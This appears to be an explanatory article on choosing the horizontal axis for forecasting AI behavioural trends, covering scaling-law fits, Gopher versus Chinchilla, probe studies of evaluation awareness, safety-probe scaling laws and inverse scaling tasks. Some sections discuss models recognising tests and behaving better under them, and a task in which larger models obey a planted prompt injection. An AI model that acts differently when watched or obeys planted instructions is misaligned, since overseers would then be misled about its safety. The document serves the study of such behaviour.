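# Choosing the independent variable for extrapolating AI behavioural trends

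## What a behavioural trend can be fitted against

A behavioural trend is a fitted relation between something that AI models do and a quantity that grows from one model to the next. Researchers measure the behaviour in existing models, plot it against that quantity, fit a curve, and extend the curve to a model that does not exist yet. The practice grew out of work on scaling laws, which relate a language model's size and training data to its error at predicting text. Extrapolation now has a place in regulation too. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for providers of the most advanced models, asks signatories to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached.

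Fitting a behavioural trend requires a behaviour *y*, an independent variable *x*, and a curve relating them. If *y* is the share of exam questions that a model answers correctly, *x* could be the model's size, the computation used to train it, its error on ordinary text, its results on other tests, or its release date. These variables can rank the same models differently, and a forecast that looks safe when fitted against one of them can be badly wrong when fitted against another.

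### The usual curve

A rate cannot fall below 0 or rise above 1, so a straight line through rates must fail somewhere. Most researchers use a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, on the logarithm of *x*:

$$y = y_0 + \frac{A - y_0}{1 + (x_{\text{mid}}/x)^{B}}$$

Here $y_0$ is the floor, $A$ is the ceiling, $x_{\text{mid}}$ is the value of *x* at which the curve is halfway between them, and $B$ is the steepness. The formula uses the logarithm of *x* because *x* often spans many orders of magnitude, and on a log scale every tenfold increase is the same size. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) uses a sigmoid for pass rates on the grounds that returns saturate, with pass rates rising slowly at first, quickly through a middle range, and slowly again near the ceiling.

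The floor need not be 0, since pure guessing on a four-option exam earns 25%. The ceiling may also sit below 1, for instance if some of the answer key is wrong. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) therefore allows both to take other values. With a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 1 the formula simplifies to a straight line in the log-odds,

$$\log\frac{y}{1-y} = \beta \log x + \alpha,$$

which is the form that Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, give for error rates against training compute.

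### Five candidates for the horizontal axis

| Independent variable | What it measures | Who can observe it for a closed frontier model | Does the developer set it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter count, *N* | Adjustable numbers in the network | The developer | Yes, before training |
| Training compute, *C* | Arithmetic operations (FLOPs) in training | The developer; outsiders can only estimate | Yes, through *N* and the amount of data |
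| Pretraining loss, *L* | Average error in predicting the next token | The developer | No, it results from training |
| Capability score | Results on many benchmarks, condensed | Anyone with access to the model | No, it results from training |
| Release date | When the model came out | Everyone | Yes, but moving it leaves the model unchanged |

Researchers disagree about which parameters to include in a model's parameter count (*N*). Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, recomputed the sizes of 50 models from their published architectures. Every result differed from the reported size, by as much as 15.2%, but refitting with the recomputed sizes barely changed the scaling results. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, tried six ways of counting parameters and also found little difference. A more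 serious problem with using *N* is that it leaves out how much data the model was trained on.

Training compute includes it. If *D* is the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words), then

$$C \approx 6ND.$$

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter per training token. Making a prediction takes about 2, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about 4. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) compares this shortcut with an itemised count for six model sizes, and the ratio of the two stays between 0.99 and 1.10. Computation spent after pretraining, for example on reinforcement learning, has to be added separately.

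For closed models, whose developers sell access but keep the parameters private, outsiders often know neither the parameter count nor the training compute. When Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 companies on disclosure, Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI earned no points for information about the model itself, a category that includes its size. The accompanying paper, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), lists training compute among the subjects companies disclose least about.

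Pretraining loss is the average negative log probability that a model assigns to each actual next token in a body of text. A loss of 2 means, roughly, that the model typically gave the right token a probability of 13.5%. The loss depends on the text and on how the model splits it into tokens, so two developers' reported losses are not directly comparable. To compare them, someone has to run both models on the same text and convert the losses to a common unit such as bits per byte. This requires access to the models' probabilities, which closed services rarely provide in full.

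A capability score can be used even when a model's compute is secret, because anyone who can query the model can test it. Ruan and colleagues condense standard benchmarks into a few principal components, and point out that this lets them include models such as GPT-4, whose compute is not public. But nobody knows the capability score or loss of an unbuilt model, so a forecaster who has fitted deception, say, against a capability score must first forecast the score. Release date doesn't need to be forecast in this way, but a trend fitted against it can't separate the effects of compute, data, training methods and everything else that changed over the same period.

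### Gopher and Chinchilla

Two models that DeepMind built in 2021 and 2022 show how far these variables can disagree. At the time, developers mostly made models larger while keeping training data at around 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models of varying size on varying amounts of data, and fitted this formula to the losses:

$$L(N,D) = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

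The constant 1.69 is the loss an ideal predictor would still have, because text is partly unpredictable. The middle term is the penalty for finite model size, and the last is the penalty for finite data. The formula implied that Gopher, DeepMind's existing model, was much too large for its compute budget. DeepMind then trained Chinchilla, a quarter of the size, on more than four times the data.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
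|---|---|---|
| Parameters, *N* | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens, *D* | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Compute, 6*ND* | 5.04 × 10²³ | 5.88 × 10²³ |
| Penalty for finite size | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Penalty for finite data | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Loss, 2022 constants | 1.993 | 1.937 |
| Loss, corrected constants | 2.000 | 1.974 |

Gopher has four times as many parameters as Chinchilla. Their training compute is about equal: 6*ND* puts Chinchilla 17% higher, but the more detailed count in the same paper gives Gopher 6.3 × 10²³ FLOPs, which puts Gopher ahead. Chinchilla has the lower loss, and it also did better on tests. It had lower error on every subset of The Pile, a large collection of texts, and scored 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. A line through the two models' MMLU scores therefore slopes downwards when plotted against parameter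 count.

The table has a row for corrected constants because the original ones were inaccurate. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published figure and refitted the formula. The loss of an ideal predictor rose from 1.69 to 1.8172. In the size penalty, the numerator became 482.01 and the exponent 0.3478; in the data penalty, they became 2085.43 and 0.3658. They traced the discrepancy to rounding in the published exponents and to an optimiser that had stopped too early, which the original team confirmed. The corrected constants imply a best ratio of about 20 training tokens per parameter, which is what Chinchilla used, rather than about 70. For the comparison here, the correction roughly halves the gap in predicted loss but doesn't change the order.

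### Two tests

Whether a given *x* is any good for forecasting comes down to two empirical questions.

A trend fitted against training compute tends to have a different slope and intercept for each model family. A model family is a set of models of different sizes that one developer trained with nearly the same recipe and data. Ruan and colleagues found that capability rises almost linearly with log compute within a family (R² above 0.9), but that families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into capability. A fit confined to one family often rests on three to five models and doesn't predict other developers' models. A fit transfers if it predicts models from families or recipes that weren't used to make it.

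Testing whether a curve fitted on weaker models predicts stronger ones requires holding out the strongest or latest models. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* instead holds out 1,000 random prompts, which is a sensible check on whether a curve holds for new questions but involves no stronger model. *Hinted Scaling Laws* comes closer to what a forecaster needs, because it refits its curve on only the smallest models and measures the error on the larger ones.

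*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) fits curves to benchmark accuracy from training runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs, then predicts accuracy for held-out runs with up to 6.7 times more compute. The average error was below 3 percentage points for both the power law it proposes and the more flexible curve it uses for comparison. This is good evidence that such fits can extrapolate by a factor of 6.7 in compute, but little evidence about whether they can extrapolate by a factor of 100.

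A variable can predict behaviour within a model family but fail to predict it across families. For example, compute may predict the behaviour of a family's largest model very well from its smaller models, even though each family follows a different trend line.

### Why a good fit does not show where the curve ends

It is tempting to skip the held-out test when the curve passes neatly through every point. The algebra of the sigmoid shows why this is a mistake. Take a floor of 0 and suppose that all the measured models lie well below the midpoint. There the curve is approximately

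$$y \approx A\left(\frac{x}{x_{\text{mid}}}\right)^{B},$$

so doubling the ceiling $A$ while multiplying $x_{\text{mid}}$ by $2^{1/B}$ changes nothing at the measured points. The same data are compatible with a behaviour that levels off at 40% and one that climbs to 80%. Something similar happens with the choice of curve. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), a sigmoid and a straight line on log compute both fit the observed stretch of reinforcement learning well, although one flattens out and the other eventually passes 100%.

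Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, measured how large this ambiguity gets for loss formulas of the Hoffmann type. They fitted four published sets of training runs with the standard procedure, then searched for other constants that matched the data at least as well. When they extended these equally good fits to 300 times the largest training compute, the predictions of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146. Imperfect optimisation caused some of that spread, but better optimisation does not remove the problem. On synthetic data, they certified two fits as within 1% of the best achievable, and the predictions still differed by a factor of 74.6.

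All of this concerns extrapolating beyond the range of *x*, where the new model was trained with more compute, or has a lower loss, than any model in the fit. Hoffmann and colleagues ran into a mild case when projections from their smallest models differed from those from larger ones.

A forecast can also fail when *x* has an ordinary value, because something changed that *x* does not record. Chinchilla, for example, had 70 billion parameters, a modest size in 2022 (GPT-3 had 175 billion), so a forecaster using *N* would have stayed within the range of known model sizes. The forecast would still have put Chinchilla below Gopher, because *N* does not reflect the large increase in training data. Using compute instead accounts for the extra data but still omits other factors. Lourie and colleagues found no visible scaling law when they tried only 4 training configurations (learning rates and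 similar settings) at each model size, but obtained an accurate one with 256, although parameter counts and data were the same in both cases.

Extrapolating beyond the fitted range of *x* and extrapolating across a change that *x* does not record need different remedies. A forecaster can reasonably handle the first by widening the error bars with distance from the range. Wider error bars do not help with the second, because every model in the fit had the old value of whatever changed, so the forecaster needs a different *x* or a separate curve. The domain of applicability of a fit, meaning the range of models and conditions in which there is evidence that its predictions hold, has to account for both problems.

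### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Exam scores measure capability, but much of the interest in forecasting behaviour is in whether future models will deceive, flatter or seek power. These are dispositions, which the research literature usually calls propensities. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes propensities, which are what a subject tends to do, from capabilities, which are what it can do. It lists 28 propensities, ranging from risk aversion to Machiavellianism. The European Commission's chapter lists capabilities and propensities separately as sources of risk, and deception appears on both lists, as an ability and as a tendency to use it. However, the chapter's glossary defines a scaling law as a relation between some development variable and a model's *performance*, which fits capabilities much better than propensities.

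Abilities and dispositions are also modelled differently. In the standard model of test-taking, the probability of success is $\sigma(a(\theta - b))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\theta$ the subject's ability, $b$ the difficulty of the question and $a$ a steepness, so more ability never lowers the probability of success. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, argue that this is the wrong shape for dispositions. They use a product of two logistic curves, one rising and one falling, so that success is likely only when the disposition lies within a band. They illustrate this with a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option has the highest expected value, at $15, but an overcautious subject takes the certain $10 and a reckless one takes the 1% chance of $500.

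A rising S-curve is a reasonable first guess for an exam score, since developers are trying to raise it and more ability helps. There is no comparable reason to expect flattery to rise or fall with scale, or even to keep moving in one direction. The rate of flattery lies between 0 and 1, so a sigmoid may still fit, but its direction is an open question. Dispositions can also change while every candidate *x* stays the same. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues pushed models from six families towards either extreme of a trait using prompts alone.

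Hoffmann and colleagues generated 25,000 unprompted samples from Chinchilla and used an automatic classifier to compare their toxicity with that of Gopher's output. The average score was 0.087 for Chinchilla and 0.081 for Gopher, a negligible difference between two models more than seven points apart on MMLU. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but in this comparison loss ranked the models correctly by MMLU score and was not a useful predictor of toxicity.

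Measuring *y* is harder too. A model that never deceives may be honest or may just be bad at deceiving, and the raw rate of deception does not distinguish the two. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues dealt with this by writing questions easy enough that ability should not limit the answer. Someone still has to decide how much of a trait each question calls for. Romero and colleagues had a language model judge this for 8,374 questions without seeing the intended answer. On a seven-level scale, its range matched the intended range exactly for 30.5% of questions and was within one level at both ends for 83.2%.

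## Evaluation awareness fitted against parameter count

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it rather than using it. If models can tell the difference and behave better under test, safety evaluations will make them look safer than they are. This awareness can be expressed, as when a model writes that a question looks like a benchmark, or internal, present only in the model's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text). Expressed awareness is uncommon. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found no sign of it in at least 93.9% of outputs from each of six models. Measuring internal awareness requires access to a model's weights, and developers who publish weights usually also publish the parameter count, so parameter count is a convenient independent variable.

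### A power law across four families

*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, 2025) fits internal awareness against parameter count. It reports on 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters from four families (Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Phi-3 and GPT-OSS), but names only ten models in those families.

They used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations. The recipe comes from Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, who had tried it on a single 70B model. It starts from 203 synthetic contrasts between testing and deployment. At each layer of the network, the probe is the difference between the two average activations, scaled to length 1:

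$$v = \frac{\bar a_{\text{test}} - \bar a_{\text{deploy}}}{\lVert \bar a_{\text{test}} - \bar a_{\text{deploy}} \rVert}$$

To score a new prompt, Chaudhary and colleagues projected its activations onto $v$ and took the average. They scored 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, some typical of tests and the others of ordinary use, and measured how well the scores separated the two groups with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen prompt from one group scores higher than a randomly chosen prompt from the other, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. A probe that ranks the groups in reverse order still separates them, so they plotted the distance from 0.5, using only the best layer of each model.

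The distance from 0.5 rose with parameter count. The paper describes the rise as a power law that would allow forecasts of deceptive behaviour in larger models, which goes well beyond the evidence. It gives no exponent and does not test the fit on held-out models. A rising power law must also fail at some size, because the distance cannot exceed 0.5. Using each model's best layer probably favours large models slightly, because they have more layers to choose from (Qwen 2.5 has 24 at 0.5B and 80 at 72B) and the layer is chosen on the same 400 prompts used for scoring. A successful probe also shows only that the information is present in the activations, not that the model acts on it or uses it to deceive.

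Gemma 3 27B did not fit the trend, and Chaudhary and colleagues left the Qwen models out of the main analysis because the small ones had unusually strong signals, mostly in late layers. They suspected contamination, meaning that test material was in Qwen's training data, and cited earlier reports of it. Dropping a family partly because it runs against the trend makes the trend look more general than it is, unless there is separate evidence that the family's data are bad.

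### More sizes within each family

In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) applied the same probing procedure to 11 models, including six sizes of Qwen 2.5. Manek also asked each model directly whether each prompt came from a test or deployment.

| Model | Best AUROC | Depth of best layer (0 = first, 1 = last) | Accuracy when asked |
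|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.711 | 0.330 | 56.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.791 | 0.960 | 49.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.792 | 0.970 | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.690 | 0.560 | 59.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.754 | 0.021 | 61.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.730 | 0.031 | 58.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 0.885 | 77.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 | 0.976 | 61.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 0.304 | 50.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.873 | 0.375 | 50.8% |
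| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.694 | 0.430 | 51.5% |

The smallest Llama has the highest AUROC, and Gemma 2 gets worse with size on both measures. With 200 prompts of each kind, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.75 is about 0.024, so the gap between Qwen's 14B and 32B models could easily be noise. Gemma's drop of 0.17 is too large to be noise. A straight line fitted to the six Qwen scores against log parameter count has a slope of −0.008 per tenfold increase in size, which is almost flat.

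Manek also tested the reason for excluding Qwen. The earlier contamination reports concerned mathematics benchmarks, so Manek gave each model the first 60% of questions from the awareness test itself and compared its continuation with the real ending. On a scale where 1 is an exact match, every model scored between 0.114 and 0.158, and Qwen's score was not unusual. The questions were also less predictable to every model than similar ones from the same dataset, whereas memorisation would have made them more predictable. Qwen's training data could still have included a lot of text about AI evaluation in general, but so could the other families' data.

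### How a pooled trend can hide the trends inside it

A smooth rise across families is compatible with a fall inside every one of them. Take three invented families:

| Family | Sizes (billions) | AUROC | Change per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, 1, 2 | 0.62, 0.60, 0.58 | −0.02 |
| B | 4, 8, 16 | 0.70, 0.68, 0.66 | −0.02 |
| C | 32, 64, 128 | 0.78, 0.76, 0.74 | −0.02 |
| All nine models | 0.5 to 128 | | +0.022 |

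The developer of family C built larger models and also did something else that raised the score, perhaps using better data. As a result, a single line through all nine points rises by 0.022 per doubling of parameter count, with an R² of 0.71 that many readers would take as evidence of a decent scaling law. Fitting one line treats the whole rise as an effect of size, so it predicts 0.79 for a 256B member of family C, while the family's own trend predicts 0.72.

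Measuring fewer models makes the problem harder to see. With only the middle model of each family, the scores are 0.60, 0.68 and 0.76, which lie exactly on a straight line.

Manek suggests that something like this happened in the 2025 study, which he describes as typically covering one or two sizes per family. That is true of Llama 3.1, which had two (8B and 70B), but Gemma 3 had five, so sparse sampling is at most part of the explanation.

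### Whether the two studies conflict

The studies used the same 203 contrasts, the same type of probe and the same test set. The only family they both measured is Qwen 2.5, whose results Chaudhary and colleagues put in an appendix. Neither study found awareness rising with size in Qwen, so their disagreement about it is over whether the family should count. They also found the strongest signal at the same layer of the 32B model. The earlier paper reports layer 2, and the later one reports a depth of 0.031, which is also layer 2 in a 64-layer network.

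For the other families, they measured different generations: Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 in 2025, and Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2 in 2026. Awareness could rise in one generation of Gemma and fall in another.

A third set of measurements is a reason for caution about the Gemma 2 result. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of probe on 36 model variants. Instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 scored 0.860 at 1B and 0.696 at 3B, very close to Manek's figures. But instruction-tuned Gemma 2 rose slightly, from 0.687 at 2B to 0.707 at 9B. The best layer of the 9B model was near the start of the network, whereas Manek found it near the end. The paper did not probe the 27B model.

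Prompt handling may explain some of these differences. *Hidden Evaluation Awareness*, a blog post on replicating this work, reports that Chaudhary and colleagues kept an instruction telling the model to guess between testing and deployment during scoring, whereas Nguyen and colleagues removed it. The post also reports that adding this instruction while building the probe lowered the AUROC of Gemma 3 1B and substantially raised that of Gemma 3 4B. Such a change could turn a falling trend into a rising one. The post is a single informal source, but Chaudhary and colleagues also found that the AUROC of GPT-OSS 20B varied a lot between three chat templates.

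It is also unclear what these probes detect. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained a probe to separate benchmark questions from chat messages in Llama 3.1 8B, then rewrote chat messages in benchmark format. The probe labelled 94.5% of the rewritten messages as evaluation. Training on data in which format and purpose varied independently cut this to 7.2%. Her original training data differ from the 203 contrasts, so the 94.5% figure does not apply directly to them, but a trend in probe scores could partly be a trend in sensitivity to format. Nayan and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.11) between a model's probe score and its ability to identify test transcripts when asked.

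Manek's results for Qwen 2.5 alone refute the claim that evaluation awareness rises with parameter count according to the same law in every open-weight family. Manek did not repeat the 2025 measurements of Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Phi-3 and GPT-OSS, so the results do not show that those measurements were wrong.

### Safety probes fitted one family at a time

In October 2026, Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, published a more careful use of parameter count. They trained probes on six tasks, such as recognising false statements, sycophancy and jailbreaks. Evaluation awareness was not among them. They built datasets of up to a million labelled examples, in pairs that share all their text except the part that decides the label, which makes it harder for a probe to succeed by reading the format. Their main fit is

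$$E(N) = A\,N^{-\alpha}, \qquad E = 1 - \text{AUROC}.$$

Since $E$ falls towards 0 as $N$ grows, this power law never gives an impossible value at large sizes, unlike a power law for the distance from 0.5. For recognising false statements in Qwen 2.5, $A$ is 0.15 and $\alpha$ is 0.22 with $N$ in billions, so each doubling of size cuts the error by about 14%. The measured error fell from 0.18 at 0.5B to 0.056 at 72B. This is the same family in which evaluation awareness showed no trend, so nothing about Qwen 2.5 itself rules out smooth scaling. The methods differ as well as the tasks. Wu and Wei trained and tested each probe on the same type of prompt, while the awareness probes were trained on 203 synthetic contrasts and tested on a different dataset.

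Each family has its own fitted $A$ and $\alpha$. Doubling the parameter count multiplies the error by 0.76 in Qwen 3.5 but by 0.93 in Ministral 3, so a pooled slope would have been wrong for both.

The fits were tested by using at least three of a family's smallest models to predict the result for the next size up, with each prediction recorded before the measurement. Of 72 predictions, 72% were within 0.02 of the measured error and 97% were within 0.05. Predictions from a straight line through the two largest fitted models were within 0.02 in 54% of cases.

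An error of 0.02 is not negligible when the quantity itself may be 0.06, and neighbouring sizes are often similar anyway. Wu and Wei therefore compared their law with the assumption that the next model has the same error as the last one. The law came within 25% of the measured value in 72% of cases and the no-change assumption in 49%. The difference becomes clearer at longer range. Fitting only Qwen 2.5 models up to 3B, they predicted the four larger ones:

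| Model predicted | Law within 0.02 | No change from 3B within 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | 64% | 64% |
| 14B | 73% | 27% |
| 32B | 64% | 27% |
| 72B | 73% | 18% |

The law predicted the 7B model no better than assuming no change, but it did far better than that assumption at 72B, 24 times the size of the largest model in the fit. These results come from only 11 combinations of probe and task, so they are rough.

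Wu and Wei gave up on a single law for all models, which let them make falsifiable predictions, most of which held. However, a few sizes in a new model family must be measured before anyone can predict the next. Wu and Wei predict how well a probe works, and a model whose sycophancy is easy to detect is not necessarily more or less sycophantic.

### What parameter count leaves out

The same paper measured several changes that don't affect the parameter count. One is the amount of training, the factor that separated Gopher from Chinchilla. During pretraining, OLMo 3 7B's probe error for false statements fell from 0.286 after 10,000 steps to 0.151 at the end of the first stage and 0.111 in the released base model. In a fit against $N$, these three values count as repeated measurements at the same $N$.

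A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so its size can be measured by its total parameter count or its much smaller active count. One such Qwen 3.5 model has about 35 billion parameters in total and 3 billion active. The trend for ordinary Qwen 3.5 models predicts an error of 0.028 from the total count and 0.089 from the active count. Wu and Wei measured 0.044, roughly what the trend predicts for an ordinary model with 13 billion parameters. Neither count accurately predicts the measured error, and Wu and Wei leave open which one to use.

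Post-training, the tuning that turns a base model into an assistant, also matters a great deal. Laws fitted on base Qwen 2.5 models overestimated the error of the instruction-tuned versions in all 56 comparisons, by 0.084 on average. When Nayan and colleagues had 37 open models classify transcripts as tests or real use, AUROC rose by only about 0.07 per tenfold increase in parameters, while instruction tuning added 0.05 to 0.17 within a family at fixed size. At that rate, matching the gain from instruction tuning through size alone would take between 5 and 270 times as many parameters. Post-training also changes how often models express awareness. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, 0.5% of outputs from the base OLMo 3 7B model showed any sign of it, compared with 3.7% after supervised fine-tuning and 2.5% after preference tuning.

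The effect of training data composition is harder to isolate because model families also differ in architecture and tuning. Fitting each family separately keeps these differences out of the trend but doesn't explain their effects, and it works only while the developer keeps data, architecture and tuning roughly constant across sizes. A fit against parameter count is therefore unreliable outside its family, and also within it if a larger model gets much more training per parameter, a sparse architecture or a new post-training recipe.

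## Inverse scaling tasks fitted against training compute

Training compute depends on the amount of data as well as model size, so it avoids the most obvious fault of parameter count. The best-known test of whether compute predicts behaviour began in 2022 with a search for tasks on which bigger models do worse.

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov et al., 2023) describes the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest offering up to $250,000. Entrants submitted tasks on which accuracy fell as GPT-3 models grew. The organisers then tested the tasks on other developers' models, including private ones from Anthropic and DeepMind, so that nobody could win by exploiting a quirk of GPT-3. The models' training compute ranged from roughly 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOPs. Of 99 submissions, 11 won third prizes. None won a higher prize, mostly because the entrants had not shown that the failures had serious consequences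 in practice.

In Sig Figs, one winning task, the model must round a number such as 93786.33378597 to two significant digits. It chooses between 94000 and 93786.33, which is the number rounded to two decimal places. In Memo Trap, another winning task, the model must complete a quote that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" so that it ends in "heavy". The correct answer is "heavy", but the proverb ends in "fonder".

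McKenzie and colleagues proposed four causes of inverse scaling. Memo Trap shows a strong prior: larger models have memorised the proverb better, so they repeat it instead of following the instruction. Sig Figs contains a distractor task, an easier task that resembles the real one. Small models can do neither and guess, while larger ones learn to round to decimal places instead of significant figures and are consistently wrong. A model may also imitate mistakes common in human writing, or pick up a misleading pattern from correct worked examples in the prompt.

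### The PaLM results

In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested four of Google's PaLM models on the 11 tasks. The largest took 2,527 zettaFLOPs to train (one zettaFLOP is 10²¹ operations), compared with 563 for Chinchilla, the model in the contest trained with the most compute. The figures below are accuracies in per cent, except for Prompt Injection, where they are losses and lower is better.

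| Task | Proposed cause | 1B | 8B | 62B | 540B | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sig Figs: round to significant figures | Distractor | 40.8 | 37.8 | 26.8 | 59.9 | U-shaped |
| Hindsight Neglect: judge a bet by its odds, not its outcome | Misleading examples | 46.7 | 20.0 | 44.8 | 88.3 | U-shaped |
| NeQA: answer a question containing "not" | Distractor | 43.7 | 46.3 | 29.0 | 40.0 | U-shaped |
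| Memo Trap: give a famous quote a new ending | Strong prior | 54.6 | 33.5 | 31.0 | 40.2 | U-shaped |
| Modus Tollens: recognise a valid deduction | Imitation | 100.0 | 0.0 | 57.7 | 76.0 | U-shaped |
| Resisting Correction: repeat a sentence, mistakes included | Strong prior | 92.6 | 72.8 | 76.7 | 82.7 | U-shaped |
| Repetitive Algebra: solve an equation instead of copying an answer | Misleading examples | 22.0 | 39.9 | 44.6 | 90.6 | Positive |
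| Redefine: use a symbol's new meaning | Strong prior | 71.5 | 64.7 | 56.7 | 44.1 | Inverse |
| Into the Unknown: pick the fact that helps answer a question | Distractor | 50.4 | 49.6 | 36.0 | 36.7 | Inverse |
| Pattern Match Suppression: break a repeating pattern | Distractor | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | Inverse |
| Prompt Injection: ignore a planted instruction | Strong prior | 0.3 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 1.7 | Inverse |

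Wei and colleagues counted six tasks that turned upward again (U-shaped), four that stayed inverse, and one that improved throughout. These labels are rough. Of the four "inverse" tasks, only Redefine got worse at every step, and the loss on Prompt Injection improved between 62B and 540B. On four of the six U-shaped tasks, the largest model still did worse than the 1B model. McKenzie and colleagues raise this objection for Resisting Correction, Memo Trap and NeQA, and it also applies to Modus Tollens. The results therefore show that a downward trend among smaller models is a poor guide to what the next model will do, but not that scale eliminates inverse scaling.

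The trends also depended on the prompt. When Wei and colleagues added one worked example, all four inverse trends became flat or U-shaped. PaLM 540B's score rose from 44.1% to 69.1% on Redefine and from 36.7% to 47.9% on Into the Unknown, where it reached 83.4% when the example also included reasoning. The model evidently had more ability than it showed under the default prompt, so the original scores partly measured how it tended to respond to that prompt. A fit against compute therefore applies, at best, to one prompt format.

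### Extending the Sig Figs trend

Suppose a forecaster in 2022 had the three smaller PaLM models and wanted to predict Sig Figs accuracy at 540B. Their training compute was 0.24, 37 and 290 zettaFLOPs. A least-squares line through the three accuracies is

$$\text{accuracy} = 39.6 - 3.95\,\log_{10} C,$$

with *C* in zettaFLOPs. At 2,530 zettaFLOPs it gives 26.2%.

| Method | Prediction for PaLM 540B |
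|---|---|
| Straight line, three smaller models | 26.2% |
| Straight line in log-odds, three smaller models | 26.4% |
| Straight line through 8B and 62B only | 15.2% |
| No change from 62B | 26.8% |
| Measured | 59.9% |

Every method misses by more than 33 points. The third row leaves out the 1B model, as a careful forecaster might, because that model saw only 40 billion tokens and the others saw 780 billion. Leaving it out makes the forecast worse. The forecasts extrapolate over a factor of 8.7 in compute, from the second-largest model to the largest. That is not much more than the factor of 6.7 over which fits to ordinary benchmarks stayed within 3 points on average.

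A turnaround in accuracy before 2,530 can't be predicted from the compute values 0.24, 37 and 290 alone. The compute at the turning point also differs between tasks. Among the same four models, accuracy was lowest at 8B for Hindsight Neglect, Modus Tollens and Resisting Correction, and at 62B for Sig Figs, NeQA and Memo Trap.

The distractor explanation makes a reversal of the trend plausible, since a sufficiently capable model should manage the real task, but it gives no estimate of the compute required. The trend reversed on two of the four distractor tasks. McKenzie and colleagues say they do not know how to predict the necessary scale.

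Trends can also reverse for the worse. The contest models' loss on Prompt Injection fell up to about 10²¹ FLOPs and then rose, apparently because the models became good enough at following instructions to obey the planted one. On Resisting Correction, the largest Anthropic model's performance changed direction more than once during a single training run.

### Later models and later tasks

McKenzie and colleagues later obtained results for GPT-4 on five tasks. The model was nearly perfect on Modus Tollens and Repetitive Algebra and did well on Into the Unknown. On Memo Trap, however, it scored below chance and below every GPT-3 model. They had no compute figure for GPT-4, so they could only mark its scores at the right-hand edge of their plots.

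Researchers have since found inverse scaling without running a contest. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports it on 115 of 1,485 problems from five standard benchmarks, with the share ranging from 3.9% in MMLU-STEM to 11.3% in BoolQ. Some problems in a set that large will show the pattern by chance. Replication across model families is better evidence. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) reports inverse scaling on 13 subtasks in at least three of four families of models that process images as well as text. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) constructs tasks on which accuracy falls as a model uses more computation to answer, which training compute does not include.

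### Curves that can change direction

A natural reply is that the forecaster used the wrong curve, since neither a straight line nor a sigmoid can turn around. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed one that can. With a single break, meaning a change of slope, it is

$$y = a + \frac{b\,x^{-s}}{\left[1 + (x/d)^{1/f}\right]^{cf}}$$

With the limiting value $a$ subtracted, this formula plots as two nearly straight segments on log-log axes. The constant $b$ sets the height of the first segment, and $s$ sets its slope. At the break, $x = d$, the slope changes by $c$. The constant $f$ sets how gradual that change is, and small values give a sharp corner. Each further break adds another bracket to the denominator, with its own $c$, $d$ and $f$. In a comparison with four older formulas, this one extrapolated best on 69% of image-classification tasks and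 75% of language tasks.

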